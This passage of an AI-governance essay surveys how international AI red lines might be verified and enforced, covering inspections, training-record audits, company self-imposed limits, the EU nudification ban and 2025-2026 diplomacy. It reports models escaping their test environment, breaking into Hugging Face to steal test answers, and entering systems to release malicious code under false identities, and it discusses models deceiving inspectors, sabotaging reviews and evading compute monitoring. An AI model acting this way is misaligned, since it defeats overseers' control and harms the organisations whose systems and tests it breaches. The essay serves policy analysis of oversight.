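One organiser replied that the team knew this history and had put "verification" and "enforcement" into the Call because of it. He thought an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect AI companies would already help tremendously. He also said he would see about adding a caveat to the FAQ. His answer is fair, but it leaves open what such an agency could find.

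The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better model. Its inspectors may interview staff at the sites they visit, and a member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever requested one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter cheating, but the treaty's strongest power remains untested after almost thirty years.

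Inspections also expose the inspected state to spying. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept and how much spying it would tolerate, rather than on a technical calculation. They ended up banning tests everywhere except underground, where a ban would have needed the inspections.

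Daley expects the same trade-off to be worse for AI. Access that reassures a rival also reveals valuable secrets, and better AI analysis helps inspectors both detect cheating and work out things they were not meant to learn.

### What inspectors could look at

Daley's test case is an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing power. A joint body would first have to locate the computing facilities. Large data centres are visible buildings with large power supplies, and only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare each country's declared chips with production and sales records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, splits the problem into checking that declared computing was used as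 claimed and checking that no undeclared computing exists. It considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which are hard to hide.

Next, the inspectors would check the training records. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips compute. Devices on the cables between chips could copy the traffic for inspectors to compare with the declared job. Or inspectors could repeat small parts of the declared training on a secure cluster to see whether they get the same results, and use power meters to check that the declared jobs account for the electricity used. If a data centre used enough electricity for 100 days of training and the declared jobs account for only 70, the operator would have to explain how the rest was used.

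Facility checks and training records are well suited to verifying limits on the size of training runs and bans on training without notice. These are probably the easiest AI limits to verify, but computing power is only a proxy for danger, and Schuett and colleagues' respondents agreed (1.20) that it should not be used alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

Inspectors who know which model a training run produced can test it themselves or confirm that the developer tested that model rather than a weaker version. This suits behavioural red lines that involve a measurable capability, such as breaking into a defended server and installing a working copy of a model. It is less convincing for a red line against deception, because a model that deceives its designers might also deceive the inspectors. Baker and colleagues also point out that confirming a model scored below a limit does not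 show that the limit keeps anyone safe.

The development process is the most intrusive thing to inspect, but probably also the most important for the limit on recursive self-improvement that the organisers demanded in September 2026. That limit concerns how a company does its research, which tests of the finished model can't reveal. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the legal site Just Security, that rules can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

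Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on certain AI research. Several have precedents:

- Full-time auditors could work inside the leading companies, as resident inspectors have done at every American nuclear plant since 1978.
- Staff from different divisions could sign regular statements that no forbidden research is under way, so that a lie would need several accomplices.
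- Whistleblowers could receive rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.
- An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tricked the system and that it was not sabotaging the review itself.

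Whistleblowers can also expose secret projects, but auditors, signed statements and code reviews work only on companies that have declared themselves. Small secret experiments are especially hard to find. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight high-end chips or their equivalent. That comes to roughly 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

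The two weapons treaties offer a rough parallel. Large training runs resemble chemical weapons production because both need big facilities and traceable supplies, while early research is closer to biological weapons work, where a small laboratory can do a lot. For now, inspectors could at least watch the people with the skills to advance the frontier, who Scher thinks number perhaps tens of thousands. Watching them will help less as AI takes over more of the research, because a government can't interview every copy of a model.

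How soon any of this could work depends on the method. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but expect that cheats could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start almost at once, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that some of the research has to begin early because it takes a long time however much money it gets. On 24 November 2026, five weeks before the Call's deadline, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih,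 Song and colleagues, still described the available methods as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing. The team included both Chinese and Western researchers, which is encouraging because neither government is likely to trust equipment that only the other side designed.

Most of these methods do little to check red lines on how AI is used. A government can run mass surveillance with ordinary models on a modest number of chips, and nothing in the training records would reveal it. The evidence would have to come from whistleblowers, journalists, courts and foreign intelligence, as it does for other abuses by states. There are even fewer ways to check that humans control nuclear launch, because a rival that could inspect the command system closely enough to confirm this would also learn how to attack the system.

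## Who would enforce a red line, and have any held so far?

No single global authority exists to stop a developer that violates an agreed red line, such as a ban on systems that break into servers and install copies of themselves. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines concede this in their FAQ and propose three layers of enforcement instead. A treaty would commit governments to the same rules, so that a developer couldn't escape them by moving abroad. Each government would put the rules into its own law, license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations severely. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would write the audit procedures and check developers in every country.

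Only a developer's own government can directly force it to comply with a red line. The technical body could report a breach, and other governments could protest or impose sanctions, but if the developer's government would rather keep the system, the treaty can do little to make that government act. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so those two governments matter far more than the rest.

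The United States has opposed the outer two layers from the start. It rejected "centralized global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025. A year later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Russia's deputy ambassador argued at the same meeting that each state should set its own controls, according to the Chinese state news agency's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

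A government that did sign could still exempt itself. The FAQ cites two binding precedents, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the EU's AI Act, and both make exceptions for national security. Launching nuclear weapons, using autonomous weapons and conducting mass surveillance are largely things that states do in the name of national security, so a red-lines treaty with the same exemption would restrain companies but not governments, which are the most dangerous users.

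### Limits that companies set themselves

There is no treaty yet, so most of the evidence comes from limits that companies impose on themselves. The organisers report that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War (the Pentagon). Over a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same limits.

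Anthropic both set these limits and judged that the department's demand was unacceptable. It kept to them against a customer with great power over it, which many critics of voluntary commitments would not have predicted. But a contract binds only one supplier, so the department could look for another with fewer scruples, which is presumably why the employees wrote their letter. A legal red line on use would bind the department itself, whichever company supplied the model.

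OpenAI set limits on its own training. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, some of its models got around the protections that kept them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and stole the answers to the test they were taking. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, describes the incident in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models. In this kind of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI was acting unilaterally but believed other leading companies would do something similar.

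OpenAI alone decided whether to pause, what the pause would cover and how long it would last. Some commentators suspected that OpenAI had given up little by pausing, since a model that keeps escaping its test environment is hard to train anyway, but outsiders have no good way to check this. Segerie complained that in July OpenAI had certified its own safeguards as adequate, and he wanted clearer conditions for lifting a pause.

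Anthropic had pledged in its rules to match a competitor's efforts to reduce the risks from highly capable models, and to delay deployment until it had done so. That pledge might have turned OpenAI's pause into a shared one. Anthropic had reason to be careful, because several versions of its Claude model had also entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities, according to Barrot. But it did not announce a pause when OpenAI did.

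Segerie accused Anthropic of "defecting" and argued that even a symbolic one-week pause would help make pausing normal. But he accepted that the pledge, as written, did not require a pause. It refers to a competitor's general approach to risk, and Anthropic decides whether its own approach is as good.

These limits affected what the companies did, but they are weak as red lines because the company that sets a limit can also change it, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did with self-replication.

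The organisers reply that this is why companies need shared rules, which would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Events in August fit the argument well. OpenAI stopped some of its training but could not make its closest rival stop too. A pledge written for roughly that situation did not produce a joint pause, whereas a common rule with an outside judge could have.

But the argument mainly explains why companies might want such a rule, and governments would have to make it. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would reject efforts to control AI as it tried to win the race with China. An American law alone would leave Chinese developers free to carry on, so the US government has much the same worry about being undercut as a careful company does. The argument therefore works only if the rule applies in both countries.

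### The EU's ban on "nudification" apps

The EU's AI Act provides the clearest recent example of a red line in law. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that produce sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material, as announced in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The second ban closely matches one of the FAQ's examples, on children's safety.

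The lawyer Luiza Jarovsky quotes the ban's definition in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). It covers selling, putting into service or using a system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio. The material must show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. An investigator can therefore ask fairly factual questions: whether the material is realistic, whether the person is identifiable, what the material shows, and whether the person consented. Most of the FAQ's entries are less usable than this definition.

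The law also bars providers from putting a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). This resembles the weaker kind of safety case, in which a developer has to show good safeguards but not prove that they can never fail. It is unclear what counts as "adequate". If a user tricks an ordinary image generator into making a fake nude image of a classmate, the user has clearly broken the law, but whether the provider has depends on how hard it tried to prevent this. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026), so companies must obey the ban for at least five weeks before the guidance is final.

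The AI Act leaves most enforcement of its bans to authorities in the member states. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. Fines of that size would matter to any large developer, but authorities will probably find it much harder to enforce the bans against small, anonymous websites outside the EU.

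The ban had applied for only a few days by early December, so nobody can yet say whether it will hold. It does show that lawmakers can write an AI prohibition with a definition, a penalty and an enforcer. But this was a fairly easy case, because no army needs nudification apps, few governments want to defend them, and victims can often recognise themselves and complain.

### Could a coalition act without the great powers?

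The organisers answer American opposition by citing the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. A coalition of middle powers and campaigners negotiated it, and it became binding on its members even though the largest military powers refused to join. Perhaps willing states could do the same for AI.

The comparison works for some red lines. A country that gives up landmines can clear its own fields and restrain its own army whatever the United States does. Similarly, the EU can keep nudification apps off its market even if the developer is American, because the developer wants European customers. A coalition could ban social scoring or AI that poses as human in the same way.

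It is much less effective for behavioural red lines. If a model escapes from a data centre in California, people in countries that signed a treaty are in as much danger as everyone else. A coalition could refuse to buy the finished product, but the danger may come during training or testing, as it did in July 2026.

Coalition members may also change their minds when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, announced that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, which Russia had never joined. Countries that had given up a militarily useful kind of AI while their rivals kept it would face a similar temptation.

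The coalition might have more power if it included the countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for red lines in September 2026, he addressed countries in the supply chain as well as those that host AI developers. Cutting off supplies could slow a developer whose government refused to sign, but it would be far more hostile than anything the mine coalition did, and some of the supplier countries depend on the United States for their defence.

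### The diplomatic record

Under the organisers' timetable, states could endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva could define them more clearly in July. A UN resolution or a group of willing states could then open treaty negotiations by the end of the year.

The Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, two days after the Call's launch, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drew its members' attention to the Call. According to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026 against autonomous weapons that operate without human control. By Segerie's count, almost every member favoured regulation or red lines of some kind. On 31 December four of the Council's members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement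 on AI and security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes it as recognising both the technology's potential and the risks of irresponsible use, which is far from a prohibition.

The India summit seems to have done little for the plan. The organisers held a workshop alongside it, but their own list of achievements includes no red line that states endorsed there. Segerie later complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had five minutes in front of more than 20 heads of state and spent 13 seconds on risks.

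The Geneva dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July under co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Guterres told the meeting that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up with, including the people building it. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. That is about five months after the Call's deadline.

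Two days after the Geneva meeting ended, OpenAI's models began breaking into Hugging Face, which probably did more than the timetable to get governments' attention. In his September speech, Türk asked where the action on AI governance was. He said that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. This is a clear red line based on observable behaviour, and OpenAI had crossed it two months earlier. Fifteen US state attorneys general had told the company to preserve the evidence, a much weaker response than a shutdown.

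France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called a meeting on 23 September because of the July incidents. Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The British foreign secretary promised to make global safety standards central to the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. A month after the meeting, Barrot wrote that it was the first step in a regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible.

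The United States and China made slower but more concrete progress on their own. They signed nothing on AI guardrails at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November.

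After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers much more than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the 2024 understanding said that humans should control the decision, and someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Neither government has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

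On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In 2025 he had wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons finished by 2026, but on 24 November he told the Security Council that negotiations still urgently needed to begin, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

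As of early December 2026, governments have not reached the kind of international agreement on AI red lines that the Call requested. All 193 members of UNESCO have adopted a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. The Council of Europe's convention is binding but sets general duties rather than listing prohibitions. Nothing enforces the US-China understandings, and the EU's bans apply only to its own market. There also appears to have been no UN resolution or ministerial statement opening treaty talks.

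Their remaining defence is that the Call has changed the debate. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* offers some evidence that such a change matters. It finds that the Security Council is held back on AI more by a lack of political will than by a lack of machinery, but that its debates already shape what states regard as acceptable. Senior UN officials now explicitly call for red lines, and the heads of two leading AI companies have asked the Council for rules.

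It is hard to tell how much of this the Call caused. Barrot gave the July incidents as his reason for the September meeting, and Segerie said CeSIA was only one of several groups pushing for AI safety in France. The debate has also shifted somewhat. Guterres suggested that countries begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He still wants firm prohibitions on weapons, but most of what he proposed is closer to the duty to run tests that Segerie had contrasted with the Call's hard limits.
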